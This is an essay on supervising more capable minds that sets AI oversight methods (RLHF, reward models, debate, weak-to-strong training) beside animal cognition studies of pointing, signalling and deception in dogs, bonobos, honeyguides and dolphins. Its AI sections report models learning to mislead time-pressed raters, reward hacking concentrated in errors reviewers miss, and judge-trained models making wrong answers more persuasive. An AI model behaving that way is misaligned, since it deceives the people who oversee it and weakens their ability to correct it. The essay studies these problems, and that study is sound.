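# What animal cognition research suggests about supervising minds much smarter than the supervisor

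## The supervision problem and the kinds of animal evidence

A supervisor sets a task, gives the reward or judges the result, while an agent does the work. The supervisor usually knows the work at least as well as the agent, as a driving examiner knows how to drive. AI developers increasingly face the opposite situation, in which people train and check systems whose output they cannot fully judge. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to deal with this problem.

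Research on animals offers some experience of supervising a more capable mind. Comparative cognition, the experimental study of how different species perceive, learn and reason, is more than a century old. Some of this work concerns animals that must decide which human to believe, and some concerns people who train animals to do things no person can. Hardly any of the experimenters had AI in mind, so it is important to identify, for each result, which party was more capable and at what.

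### How people's judgements train an AI model

A language model is trained in two broad stages. In pre-training, it learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Post-training then refines the model for use, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs a developer wants and penalizes others. When the rewards are based on people's preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

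The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides RLHF into three steps. First, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A separate reward model then learns from many such comparisons to predict the preferred answer, and scores each answer. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, while subtracting a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The penalty is needed because a reward model scores any text, even nonsense. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that too much optimization can produce nonsense that scores well.

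People judge only a sample of the answers, so for most of the training the reward model stands in for them, mistakes included. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a person short of time approves it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training optimizes the score, so it improves correctness only as far as the three agree.

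In mathematics and programming, developers can often avoid this difficulty by rewarding a model for passing an automatic check, which involves no human opinion. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of their examples is deciding what many overlapping safety experiments that share some assumptions imply about a new model. They argue that human approval does not indicate correctness on such tasks.

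### When the judge falls behind

A rater who cannot follow an answer may mark good work down. *Deep Learning for Physicists* raises this as a way human feedback could hold a strong model back, and physicists recently had the same problem when grading models rather than training them. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations for which experts had supplied the answers. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at first seemed to have failed several problems that it had solved. When the experts rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the agent's final score was 49 out of 50.

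Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-examine cases that had counted as model errors on three sets of problems from public sources. The grader or the problem was at fault in 148 of the 152 cases, and the model in the other four. Much of this was clerical and had little to do with anyone being outclassed. For example, an automatic grader gave no credit to an answer algebraically identical to the reference. In both studies, experts could still settle the matter by checking again, which takes a lot of work but means they were far from helpless.

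The opposite mistake is approving bad work, and training can make it worse. If a model makes many kinds of error and reviewers catch most of them, training discourages those kinds but not the rest. Bowkis and colleagues therefore expect the remaining errors to be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to notice. This is one way reward hacking can arise, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

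Wen and colleagues seemed to have found this happening with human raters. They gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. After RLHF, the model was hardly more accurate, but the raters' approval of its wrong answers rose from about 47% to 70% in one version of the experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, then found major bugs in the training setup. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. In a longer write-up under the same title, they do not reject the general argument that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. It seems right to conclude that the incentive exists in theory, but that Wen and colleagues' 2024 figures are poor evidence of its size. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond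 Human Supervision* (2026) reports that training against an AI judge can make wrong answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

Feedback can also be poor where there is no ability gap. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rating AI answers about mental health barely agreed on some qualities, so a label reflected the rater more than the answer. A more capable judge would not obviously solve this problem.

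### Shaping and verifying

RLHF combines shaping and verifying, two jobs that are better kept separate. Shaping means changing what an agent does through reward, punishment, selection or training labels, as when a parent pays a child for tidying a bedroom. Verifying means finding out whether a claim or a piece of work is correct. Someone who doesn't know how to fix a tap can still verify a repair by turning the tap off and watching for drips.

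Someone who is worse at a job, then, is not necessarily worse at checking it. It is also possible to shape behaviour without checking the results. A parent who never looks under the bed still changes the child's behaviour, possibly by teaching the child to push things under it. So when an animal study shows a weaker party getting a stronger one to do something, that does not by itself show that the weaker party can tell whether the thing was done well.

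AI researchers have proposed methods for both jobs. Weak-to-strong generalization, which Bowkis and colleagues credit to Burns and colleagues (2023), is a form of shaping in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. Researchers hope the stronger model will use abilities it already has to outperform the weaker model instead of copying its mistakes.

Debate is meant to help a weaker judge verify the answers of strong models. The models argue against each other, and the judge decides which is right. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) credits the idea to Irving and colleagues (2018). The rationale given in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is that an opponent's objections may give the judge information that the answer alone would not.

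### Three kinds of animal evidence

**Weaker animals judging humans.** In these studies, a dog or a chimpanzee watches people and has to work out which of them knows where the food is, or which one is misleading it. The animal is less capable than the people it judges, as human supervisors would be relative to a more capable AI, so these studies are the closest match for the verifying half of the problem. They can show what cues a weak judge relies on and whether it learns to discount a bad informant. They provide little evidence about shaping, since the animal neither sets the task nor trains the human. The human's deceptions also usually follow an experimenter's script, whereas a model in training adjusts to whatever its judge accepts. The animal may also fail partly because it lacks the language, written records and colleagues that human supervisors can rely on.

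**Humans supervising animals that exceed them in one ability.** Pigeons, for instance, have learned to sort tissue images and mammograms into benign and malignant. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (Bräuer, Hanus et al., 2020) reports that the birds applied the skill to new images and performed as well as experienced human pathologists. Trained animals let researchers study the supervisor's whole job, from setting the task and rewarding correct answers to deciding how far to rely on the result. But the animal's advantage is narrow. The trainer is far ahead of the pigeon in nearly everything else, controls its food, and need not worry that it understands what the test is for. The trainer can usually also check the pigeon's answers another way, such as against a pathologist's diagnosis, which people supervising an AI may be unable to do.

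**Pairs of wild species in which one deceives, serves or steers the other.** A familiar example is the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Unlike most experiments, these pairings involve a long contest with real stakes in which both sides keep adapting. They can show which defences hold up, and what keeps a partner useful when it could gain by cheating. However, nobody designed these arrangements, and neither species is trying to supervise the other. Natural selection also works across generations, while a developer can retrain a model in weeks. The evidence is subject to survivorship bias, because biologists can study only the pairs that lasted. It is often unclear which species is more capable, or whether that question means much.

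### Why the ability gap belongs to a task

Bräuer and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to rank species on the single scale that "much smarter" suggests, because a species can be outstanding at one thing and ordinary at another. New Caledonian crows make elaborate tools but do not stand out at learning from one another. Dogs are very good at reading human signals, but wolves are better at using physical cause and effect to find hidden food. Clark's nutcrackers, birds that store food, can remember more than a hundred hiding places for months, far beyond what an average person can do.

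Pigeons do better than people on a version of the Monty Hall puzzle. The player picks one of three doors, sees one of the losing doors opened, and may then switch to the remaining door. Switching wins more often than staying. The pigeons came to switch on nearly every trial, but the people did not.

Bräuer and colleagues argue from counterexamples and do not deny that abilities sometimes cluster. *In what sense are dogs special?* (Lea and Osthaus, 2018) notes a revival of interest in ranking species by intelligence. Lea and Osthaus decline to join it, but they also reject an older view that nonhuman species do not differ in any interesting way. Some average ranking may yet prove defensible, but it would be of little use to a supervisor, who needs to know whether a particular agent is ahead on a particular task.

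Even for a single ability, the apparent gap depends on the test. In early studies, chimpanzees had to beg from people and did poorly at taking account of what those people could see. Other researchers later had two chimpanzees compete over food, which is closer to how chimpanzees live, and the animals did take account of what their rival could see.

The evidence from dogs is less clear. Object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight, and human infants reach its last stage at 18 to 24 months, according to *Object permanence in domestic cats (Felis catus)*. The test for that stage is invisible displacement. The experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container out of view, leaves the reward in a new place and shows the container empty. Dogs often fail to search in the new place. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition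 approaches to AI systems*, present this as a plain case of underrating. They say early studies concluded that dogs lacked the ability, when in fact the moving container was distracting them.

Lea and Osthaus give a different history, in which the earliest experimenters concluded that dogs reached the highest stage, later researchers came to doubt it, and most now attribute the dogs' successes to learned associations. But Lea and Osthaus also cite the finding that dogs do worse when the container moves, even if they can see the whole move, so the test probably did hide some ability, though how much is still disputed.

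AI systems are uneven too. The *International AI Safety Report* describes their capabilities as "jagged" because they succeed on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks. Chandra and colleagues, whose best agent solved nearly every calculation, say that in their experience such agents are poor at judging which problems are worth solving. Tests of AI can also mislead. Voudouris and colleagues note that language models' trouble with adding large numbers often came from how the software split the digits into chunks, and that splitting them differently greatly improved the results.

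### Measuring how good a judge is

Suppose a supervisor checks 200 answers, of which 20 are wrong. The supervisor flags 15 of the wrong ones and 18 of the 180 right ones. Sensitivity is the share of true cases a test catches, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of non-cases it clears, here 162 out of 180, or 90%. The supervisor is right about 177 answers, an accuracy of 88.5%.

A second supervisor approves everything without reading it. This supervisor catches no errors but is right 180 times out of 200, or 90%, which is more often than the careful supervisor. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, corrects for this by giving the careful supervisor 82.5% and the second supervisor 50%, which is no better than chance.

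The share of flags that are justified also depends on how common errors are. Of the careful supervisor's 33 flags, 15 are justified. If only 4 of the 200 answers were wrong, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 3 justified flags and about 20 false alarms.

The example above counts a wrong answer as a "case", so a rater who approves one misses a case. Wen and colleagues call the same error a false positive because they count correct answers as the positives.

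These figures measure the judge's ability only if the judge reaches the verdicts without outside cues. A blind test guards against such cues by ensuring that nobody who could influence the judge knows the right answers. If an assistant who knows which 20 answers are wrong frowns slightly when handing each of them over, some of that 75% sensitivity is due to the assistant. Clever Hans, a horse famous in the early 1900s for seeming to do arithmetic, turned out to depend on unconscious cues from his owner in a similar way.

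## What different species manage to communicate

Clever Hans's owner gave the horse signals without meaning to. A supervisor also has to send signals on purpose, to tell the agent what to do, and needs a way for the agent to report what it has found. Partners of different species share no language, so they usually rely on a few gestures or calls.

### Following a pointing finger

The standard test is the object-choice task. An experimenter hides food under one of several containers, a person points at the right one, and the animal chooses. If it chooses correctly more often than chance, and control trials show that it can't do so by smell, it has understood something from the gesture. With two containers, pointing conveys one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question, and with eight it would convey only three bits. The person knows where the food is and the animal doesn't, so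 the task measures how well a supervisor can instruct an agent, not how well a supervisor can judge one.

Dogs follow pointing from a very young age without explicit training, according to Piotti and Kaminski's *Do Dogs Provide Information Helpfully?* (2016). They cite earlier studies in which dogs did better at this than wolves raised under identical conditions, unless the wolves had extensive training.

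Lampe, Bräuer and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of domestication and ontogeny on cognition in dogs and wolves*, found a smaller difference. They tested 12 wolves, 14 dogs living in packs under the same conditions, and 12 pet dogs, with 28 trials per animal. In some trials the experimenter got the animal's attention and then looked or pointed at the container that held food. In others she reached for the container or tried to open it, without addressing the animal. In a third set she hid under the table, and the animal had only physical clues, such as the noise of food in a shaken container. All three groups followed the looking and pointing about equally well, but only the wolves used the physical clues.

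No group used the reaching, although it showed the location as reliably as pointing did. One explanation Lampe and colleagues offer is that animals used to people act on a human cue only when the person addresses it to them. This is uncertain, since dogs in an earlier study did follow a reach. If this explanation is right, an agent can ignore good evidence of what its supervisor wants because nobody presented that evidence as an instruction.

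The wolves had a lot of contact with humans, so their success shows what wolves can learn, but perhaps not what comes easily to them. Benz-Schwarzburg, Monsó and Huber (2020), in *How Dogs Perceive Humans and How Humans Should Treat Their Pet Dogs*, describe two rival accounts. In one, domestication gave dogs new social skills for working with humans. In the other, wolves already cooperated closely with each other, and domestication mainly made their descendants less afraid of humans.

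Apes are surprisingly bad at interpreting pointing. Piotti and Kaminski cite work in which chimpanzees, unlike young children, failed to infer from an adult's pointing where something was hidden. Being good at solving problems evidently doesn't make an animal easy to instruct.

### Information or command?

A dog that walks to the right container may have taken the pointing to mean "the food is there" or "go there". Its choice is the same either way, but the difference matters when the dog knows something the person doesn't. A dog that treats pointing as information could weigh it against what it has seen, while a dog that treats it as an order would just go. Researchers can try to separate the two by pointing at the wrong container, as experiments on deception do, or by testing whether dogs ever inform people.

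Piotti and Kaminski describe an earlier experiment in which someone hid an object while another person was out of the room. When that person came back and asked the dogs to find it, they reliably showed where it was only if they wanted it themselves. In a follow-up with two hidden objects, one that the person had been using and one that she had ignored, the dogs did not distinguish between them. That fits the command reading, in which the dog responds to a request to fetch without knowing that the person lacks information, but the dogs may also simply not have cared to help.

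Piotti and Kaminski tried again with 24 pet dogs, which watched a woman write in a notepad. While she was away, a helper hid a dog toy in one box and put the notepad, an irrelevant stapler or nothing in the other. The woman returned, searched, and asked the dog where "it" was. The dogs mostly drew her attention to the toy, though they were more persistent when the other box held the notepad. Dogs in a second experiment were also more persistent about the object she needed. Piotti and Kaminski think the dogs may have been trying to inform her, or may only have recognized the notepad as what she was looking for, without understanding that she didn't know where it was. That question remains open, but it seems clearer that a dog's own interests largely determine what it reports.

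### Bonobos that point for an uninformed partner

A more useful agent would notice what its supervisor doesn't know and share it without being asked. *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) tested whether three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco, do this. Kanzi was famous from the ape language projects, in which apes learned to associate printed symbols and gestures with meanings.

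Each bonobo sat across a table from a human partner and watched a second person hide food under one of three cups. If the partner found the food, the bonobo got it. A barrier stood between the partner and the cups during the hiding. In 24 trials it was solid, so the partner could not see where the food went, and in another 24 it had a window he could see through. In both conditions, the partner then waited ten seconds, looking over the cups and asking aloud where the food was, so his behaviour after the hiding gave the bonobo no clue whether he knew.

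The bonobos pointed more often and sooner when their partner had not seen the food being hidden. Their odds of pointing were about 3.4 times as high (95% confidence interval roughly 1.5 to 8), and they usually pointed to the right cup. In a separate control, Nyota pointed more when an uninformed partner was present than when he was alone, so he was not just reaching for the food.

This is better evidence than researchers had before. *Bonobos modify communication signals according to recipient familiarity* reported that bonobos signal differently to familiar and unfamiliar people, but noted that emotional state might explain the difference. Townrow and Krupenye also cite a finding that wild chimpanzees gave more alarm calls near groupmates who didn't know about a snake, but fear could have played a part.

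Three animals is a very small sample. Catherine Crockford, a primate researcher who spoke to Michigan Public (2025), called the study valuable but said the effect appeared in "at least two of three" of the animals. Tauzin, in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, replies that results from considerably larger samples, in which participants' previous experience could not have had an influence, point the other way, and that the ability might be specific to humans. Townrow and Krupenye leave open whether the bonobos wanted to change what the partner knew or only what he did. For a supervisor, the distinction may not matter much as long as the agent speaks up at the right moment. But the bonobos were asking for food for themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that they would volunteer a fact that only the partner needed.

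### Honeyguides and honey hunters

Greater honeyguides are African birds that eat beeswax. They know where wild bees nest, but the bees can sting them to death. People can subdue the bees with smoke and cut the nest out of the tree, but they find far fewer nests without the birds' help. Young honeyguides try to guide people within weeks of leaving the nest, without any training.

A hunter calls as he walks. A honeyguide that wants to cooperate approaches, chatters, and flies from tree to tree while he follows. Near the bees' nest it often changes its call, and then it goes quiet. The hunter looks for the nest, takes the honey, and leaves wax behind.

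Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, tested whether the hunter's call has any effect. Yao hunters in Mozambique use a loud trill followed by a grunt. Spottiswoode walked with two of them on 72 searches of 15 minutes each, while a speaker played the Yao call, ordinary human words or the sounds of a dove, according to Science News' *Humans, birds communicate to collaborate*. The Yao call raised the chance that a honeyguide would guide them from about 33% to 66%, and the chance of finding a nest this way from 17% to 54%.

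The Hadza of Tanzania whistle instead. Spottiswoode and Wood, in *Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides* (2023), played the Hadza whistle and the Yao call from Mozambique in both countries, with a hunter calling his own name as a control. In Tanzania, birds offered to guide on 82% of searches with the local whistle, 24% with the Yao call and 26% with the control. In Mozambique, they did so on 73% of searches with the local call, 26% with the Hadza whistle and 50% with the control. Honeyguides most likely learn the signal that local people use, since the local calls did not carry better over their home ground and neither call worked best in both countries.

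Spottiswoode and Wood also estimate how many nests a hunter would miss by using the wrong call. Hadza hunters find about 3.3 nests an hour with a bird's help and 0.5 without it. A hunter who whistles has a 0.81 chance of getting that help, so he can expect roughly 0.81 × 3.3 + 0.19 × 0.5, or 2.8 nests an hour. With the Yao call, his chance falls to 0.24 and he can expect 0.24 × 3.3 + 0.76 × 0.5, or 1.2. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Neither side gains by abandoning the shared signal on its own, so the signal stays stable even if its form is arbitrary.

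### Do honeyguides mislead people?

Honey hunters across Africa say birds have led them to dangerous animals, especially snakes, according to the researcher Jessica van der Wal in Mongabay's *Malice or memory lapse* (2025). Some traditions explain this as punishment for leaving the bird no wax, while the Yao regard it as a helpful warning.

*To Bees or Not to Bees* (Lloyd-Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode, 2025) gives the first good numbers on how often honeyguides lead people to something other than bees. In 2018, this happened in four of 108 guided hunts at the study site in Mozambique, which ended at a puff adder, a black mamba, a python and a dead galago (a small nocturnal primate). Two of the researchers had no such case in about 350 other hunts there between 2013 and 2024. The birds' signals didn't warn the hunters, because the birds behaved much as they do at a bees' nest. All four went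 quiet on arrival, and in the two hunts with usable recordings they had switched to the usual call for a nearby nest.

To test the punishment theory, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues checked whether people hunting nearby in the previous week had harvested a nest, which leaves wax for the bird. Where a bird later led people to another animal, an average of 31% of the earlier hunts had ended in a harvest, compared with 57% where it led them to bees. The punishment theory predicts a difference in that direction, but with only four hunts in one group and seven in the other, it could easily be chance. The researchers also could not tell whether the same birds were involved.

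The stronger objections are indirect. Hunters cover so much ground that they probably seldom meet the same bird twice, which would make punishment pointless, and birds elsewhere keep guiding people who deliberately withhold wax. Lloyd-Jones and colleagues think it more likely that the bird remembers several notable places and heads for the wrong one. Four cases are too few to establish that, but they give little reason to suspect deceit.

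### Dolphins and fishers

At Laguna in southern Brazil, fishers stand along the edge of a canal with throw-nets, waiting for migrating mullet that they can't see in the murky water. Wild bottlenose dolphins herd the fish towards them. When a dolphin dives with an arched back, or slaps the water with its head or tail, the fishers cast their nets. The nets break up the school, which makes the fish easier for the dolphins to catch. The dolphins are better than the people at locating mullet but worse at catching many at once.

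Cantor, Farine and Daura-Jorge (2023), in *Foraging synchrony drives resilience in human–dolphin mutualism*, studied the partnership using drones, underwater microphones, sonar and other methods. When fishers and dolphins acted in synchrony, the fishers were 17 times as likely to catch any mullet, and the dolphins were almost three times as likely to hunt actively underwater. The dolphin figure is based on the buzzing sounds dolphins make when closing in on prey, which suggest a catch but don't prove one.

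Machado, Daura-Jorge and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronous human–dolphin foraging increases fishing success despite prey unpredictability*, used sonar to count mullet over 14 days in 2018 to test whether fishers and dolphins both do well simply because fish are plentiful. Fishers followed a dolphin's cue in 280 casting events, and in another 220 they either didn't follow a cue or had none to follow. They caught 1,658 of the 1,921 fish when they followed a cue, or about six per event, compared with little more than one per event otherwise. In the statistical model, synchrony had 2.4 times as strong an effect on the catch as the abundance of mullet.

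The model uses hourly averages, so it could miss a school that passed within reach for a minute. Some of the advantage may come from dolphins giving cues exactly when fish are there, but that timing is the information the fishers need. Nobody has counted what the dolphins catch, which is a bigger gap in the evidence.

| | Honeyguides and hunters | Dolphins and fishers |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Hunter's local call; bird's chatter, flight and silence | Dolphin's arched dive, or head or tail slap |
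| Who acts | Bird finds the nest; people smoke out the bees and open it | Dolphins herd the fish; people cast nets |
| Who can check | People see whether there is a nest; bird sees whether there is wax | People see what is in the net; dolphins find fish or don't |
| What people gain | Honey | Mullet |
| What the animals gain | Beeswax | Probably easier hunting |

### When a narrow channel is enough

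Both partnerships suggest that a few signals are enough if the two sides recognize them, want the same result, and can both see whether they got it. A honeyguide in Tanzania seldom comes to a Yao call, which it doesn't recognize, though it presumably wants wax just as much as when it hears a whistle and could see the result just as well. The chimpanzees that failed to follow a pointing finger also didn't recognize the signal.

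Even a signal that both sides understand may specify very little. Honeyguides often lead Yao hunters to nests that the hunters decide not to harvest because the tree is too big or too hard to cut, or there seems to be too little honey. Hunters can call to ask the bird for a bees' nest, but they have no call for "plenty of honey in a soft tree", so they inspect each nest and walk on if it won't do. People can give a language model far more detailed instructions, but they still have to notice what they left out.

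The problems are more serious when the two sides want different results. The dogs preferred to report their own toy, and chimpanzees reportedly don't point for people unless they benefit. Even honeyguides are dependable only in the right arrangement. According to the University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016), they lay their eggs in other birds' nests, where the honeyguide chick kills its foster siblings.

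But partners' interests don't have to match completely. The Hadza bury or burn much of the wax, believing that a hungry bird will guide them again, and the birds continue to cooperate. Other honeyguides eat wax after the harvest without having guided anyone, according to *Guides and cheats*. A partnership can survive a fair amount of this as long as the birds still gain from guiding, but it may not survive a shortage. *Facilitative interspecific interactions in marine vertebrates across scales* warns that when mullet are scarce or synchrony is low, the fishing partnership at Laguna could come to benefit only one side, or turn into stealing each other's fish. Some species punish partners that cheat, most famously cleaner fish and their clients, but honeyguides and hunters can't force each other to cooperate.

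The snakes show why it also matters that people can see the result. The hunters discovered the bird's mistake by looking, usually after walking a few hundred metres. If they had put out wax whenever a bird went quiet, without looking, they would have rewarded it whether it led them to snakes or bees. They couldn't see why the bird had taken them there, and people have disagreed about that at least since a European traveller wrote down the first such account in 1776.

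Unlike a honeyguide, an AI system can explain itself at any length. But the explanation comes from the same source as the answer, and it helps only if the supervisor can check it or has some other reason to trust it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks where people lack clear criteria for a good answer. On those tasks, the supervisor may not be able to check the answer the way a honey hunter can walk up to the tree and look for bees.

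## How weaker animals detect deception and how deceivers adapt

A dog choosing between two containers usually can't check them first, as a honey hunter can check the tree. It has to go by what a person indicates, and if the person misleads it, the dog finds out only after choosing.

### Dogs and people who point at the wrong container

Dogs become wary of someone who has misled them. In Takaoka and colleagues' *Do dogs follow behavioral cues from an unreliable human?* (2014), an experimenter pointed at whichever of two containers held food, and most pet dogs followed. The experimenter then showed each dog what was in both containers and pointed at the empty one. When the experimenter went back to pointing at the food, many fewer dogs followed, and those that didn't missed out on it. In a second experiment, a new person did the pointing in the last phase and the dogs followed, so they distrusted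 the person who had misled them and hadn't simply lost interest in the game.

The dogs could recognize the false pointing because they had seen inside the containers. *What's the point?* (Pelgrim, Espinosa and colleagues, 2021) concludes from earlier experiments that dogs can ignore a false point if they know where the food is, but not if the pointing is all they have to go on. In the paper's first experiment, 35 dogs watched someone hide a treat under one of two cups before a stranger pointed at the right cup (for 16 dogs) or the wrong one (for 19). The dogs followed correct pointing more often than chance, and were more likely to ignore the pointing when it was wrong. This counts against the strictest version of the idea that dogs treat pointing as a command, because then they should have followed correct and incorrect pointing equally. It also suggests that a weak judge needs at least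 some cases where it knows the answer independently.

Dogs may learn to avoid a deceitful person without thinking about that person's intentions. *Dog's Discrimination of Human Selfish and Generous Attitudes* describes an experiment by Petter and colleagues in which a cooperative person always stood behind the container with food and a deceitful one always stood behind an empty container. The dogs learned to go to the food, and they learned equally well when the researchers replaced the two people with boxes of different colours. Boxes have no intentions, so the simplest explanation is that the dogs associated one person, or one colour, with food and the other with none.

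According to Pelgrim and colleagues, the dogs in that experiment followed the deceitful person's pointing about as often as expected by chance. If there are only two containers, someone who always points at the wrong one reveals the right one as reliably as an honest person does. A dog that understood this would have gone to the other container every time. The dogs seem to have stopped relying on the pointing without learning that it was always wrong.

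Learning from results can also lead a judge to trust someone for no good reason. Bhattacharjee, Dev and colleagues (2017, *Free-ranging dogs show age related plasticity*) tested street dogs in India. A person who didn't know which of two bowls held chicken pointed to one at random. On the first trial, 52% of the adult dogs that approached went to the bowl the person had pointed at, about what one would expect if they ignored the gesture. But after following a point and finding food, adults followed the next one in 14 out of 16 cases. Only adults adjusted like this, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues present it as sensitivity to the person's reliability. But because the pointing was random, a correct point didn't make the next one more likely to be correct.

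### When a person's choice outweighs what the dog can see

A person can sometimes sway a dog's choice even when the dog has good evidence of its own. In *Do Dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) Make Counterproductive Choices*, Marshall-Pescini, Passalacqua and colleagues (2012) put two plates in front of each dog, one with six pieces of food and one with a single piece. Without interference, 73% of the 137 dogs chose the larger portion on at least four of six trials. The experimenter then showed interest in the single piece, in different ways for different groups of dogs, before letting the dog choose.

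Dogs choosing between a single piece of food and a larger portion chose the larger portion less often after a woman picked up the single piece and held it near her mouth. The same happened when she also looked at the dog and said how good the food was. Talking and looking without touching the food had a weaker effect. In one group, a hidden person lifted the food with a fishing rod, and those dogs still preferred the larger portion, so the food's movement alone was not enough to change their preference.

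Attention alone doesn't explain the result either. With another group of dogs, the experimenter moved her empty hand from the plate to her mouth. This held the dogs' attention about as well as picking up the food did, but it didn't change their choices. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues suggest that the dogs may have seen the grasp as intentional, or as an invitation to take "their" food. If they saw it as an invitation, they may have known which plate had more and still deferred to the experimenter. She also wasn't lying, since there was food on the plate she preferred. But the dogs still gave up a better option they could see, and a supervisor who defers to an impressive agent could do the same.

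### Honest mistake or deliberate deception?

A person may give bad advice because she is misinformed or because she wants to mislead. The distinction matters to a supervisor because better information would solve only the first problem. *Dogs follow human misleading suggestions more often* (Lonardo, Volter and colleagues, 2021) came closest to testing whether dogs are sensitive to this difference.

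*Canine perspective-taking* (Huber and Lonardo, 2023) describes the procedure. During the warm-up, one experimenter (the hider) put food in a bucket and sometimes moved it to a second bucket. Another (the communicator) always suggested the correct bucket to the dog. Each dog then had a single test trial, in which the dog and the communicator both saw the hider put food in the first bucket, and the dog also saw the hider move it to the second. For half the dogs, the communicator saw the move too, so she had a true belief about where the food was. For the other half, she was out of the room during the move and had a false belief. In both cases she then suggested the first bucket, which was empty.

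Most of the 260 dogs went to the bucket with the food. But in the first two experiments, 48% followed the communicator when she had a false belief, compared with 29% when she had a true one. One of these experiments also ruled out the possibility that her return to the room had disrupted the dogs' memory of the move.

In the Royal Society's *Are dogs sensitive to human mental states* (2021), the researchers suggest that the dogs may have seen the misinformed communicator's advice as an honest mistake and the informed communicator's as deceitful. Huber and Lonardo later call this possibility "highly speculative". They point out that a dog could respond to whether the communicator was in the room by following a simple rule, such as that people look for things where they last saw them. The experiment also can't distinguish a dog that thinks the communicator has a false belief from one that thinks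 she merely doesn't know.

The direction of the effect is also odd. *Investigating belief understanding in children*, which used a similar task, notes that theories based on human understanding of false beliefs predict that a dog would instead disregard advice from someone who did not see the move. Terriers showed the predicted pattern in a follow-up with 40 terriers and 40 Border collies. Of the terriers, 20% followed the misinformed communicator and 50% the informed one, compared with 55% and 30% of the collies. Nobody predicted this difference between breeds, so it needs testing on more dogs before anyone bases a theory on it.

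Lonardo, Berndl and colleagues (2025), in *Is dogs' tendency to follow human misleading communicative cues*, tried to remove the visible clues. The communicator now faced the wall and could follow the food only by the sound of bells on the bucket lids. The hider gave her a false belief by moving the food silently, using a lid whose bells had no clappers. In a third group, the food moved just as silently, but she watched. If the dogs reacted only to the sounds, those in the two silent groups should have behaved alike.

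Of the 80 dogs in each group, 50% followed the communicator when she had a false belief, 39% when she had heard the move and 38% when she had seen it. The differences were in the same direction as in the 2021 study, but they were statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the data from both. One explanation they consider is that some dogs in the earlier study had relied on whether the communicator was in the room, which is a difference in behaviour rather than belief. Another is that dogs don't realize someone facing a wall can still be listening.

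The 2025 experiment shows more clearly how much a confident suggestion can influence a dog's choice. In the last part of the warm-up, when the communicator correctly recommended the second bucket, only about 4% of dogs went to the empty one the first time the food moved. In the test, when the communicator recommended the empty bucket, 42% did. The researchers had kept only dogs that followed the communicator when the dogs had no information of their own, so the sample was fairly trusting.

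### Do dogs form reputations of people?

Dogs may learn from being misled, but the evidence that they remember which people are worth dealing with is surprisingly weak. In *Do dogs form reputations of humans?*, Jim, Belfiore and colleagues (2025) gave 40 pet dogs six encounters each with a generous woman, who fed them, and a selfish one, who said they couldn't have the food and turned away. The dogs then had 12 chances to approach one of the two, and both women kept behaving as before.

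As a group, the dogs showed no preference, and they didn't develop one over the 12 trials. Age made no difference, and neither did watching the women feed or refuse another dog. Three dogs individually favoured one of the women, but about two out of 40 would do so by chance, and one of the three preferred the selfish woman. An earlier study of nine wolves and six dogs living in packs, *Wolves and dogs fail to form reputations of humans* (Jim, Plohovich and colleagues, 2022), also found no preference in either group, although some individual animals came to prefer the generous person.

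The 2025 paper lists six earlier studies in which dogs preferred the better of two people after dealing with both, and five in which they did not. *Dogs (Canis familiaris) Evaluate Humans on the Basis of Direct Experiences Only* (Nitzschner, Melis and colleagues, 2012) found that dogs stayed longer near a person who had played with them than near one who had ignored them. The dogs showed no preference after only watching the two people interact with another dog. Some early studies seemed to show that dogs judge people by watching them, but later experiments traced this to the dogs' tendency to return to where they had seen something interesting happen.

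The tests may not have given dogs much reason to keep track of the women. Fifteen of the 40 dogs in the 2025 study consistently favoured one side, whichever woman stood there. The women kept changing places, so a dog that always went left would still get sausage about half the time. Dogs may still be able to form reputations of people. The null results show only that they don't do so readily when a wrong choice loses them a small piece of sausage and they get another chance a minute later.

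The dog studies give good evidence that dogs learn from their own losses, but very little that they infer intent. Learning from losses can protect a judge from an informant who misleads it often, but not from one who is honest until the one occasion that matters. Even with the frequent deceiver, the judge has to find out each time it was misled and be able to withstand the early mistakes. To catch the informant who lies only once, it would need to work out beforehand that she had something to gain by lying. In the bucket experiments, the communicator had been right every time until the test, and almost three in ten dogs followed her to the empty bucket even though she had watched the food being moved out of it.

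### Why it can pay to believe a frequent liar

A bird that ignores a correct alarm call may die, which is a greater loss than the snack a dog misses by ignoring correct pointing. Fork-tailed drongos, black songbirds of southern Africa, take advantage of this. They watch for predators and give alarm calls that other animals find useful. But *African Bird Shouts False Alarms to Deceive and Steal, Study Shows* (Morell, 2014) reports that drongos sometimes call when there is no danger, then take the food that starlings or meerkats drop as they flee.

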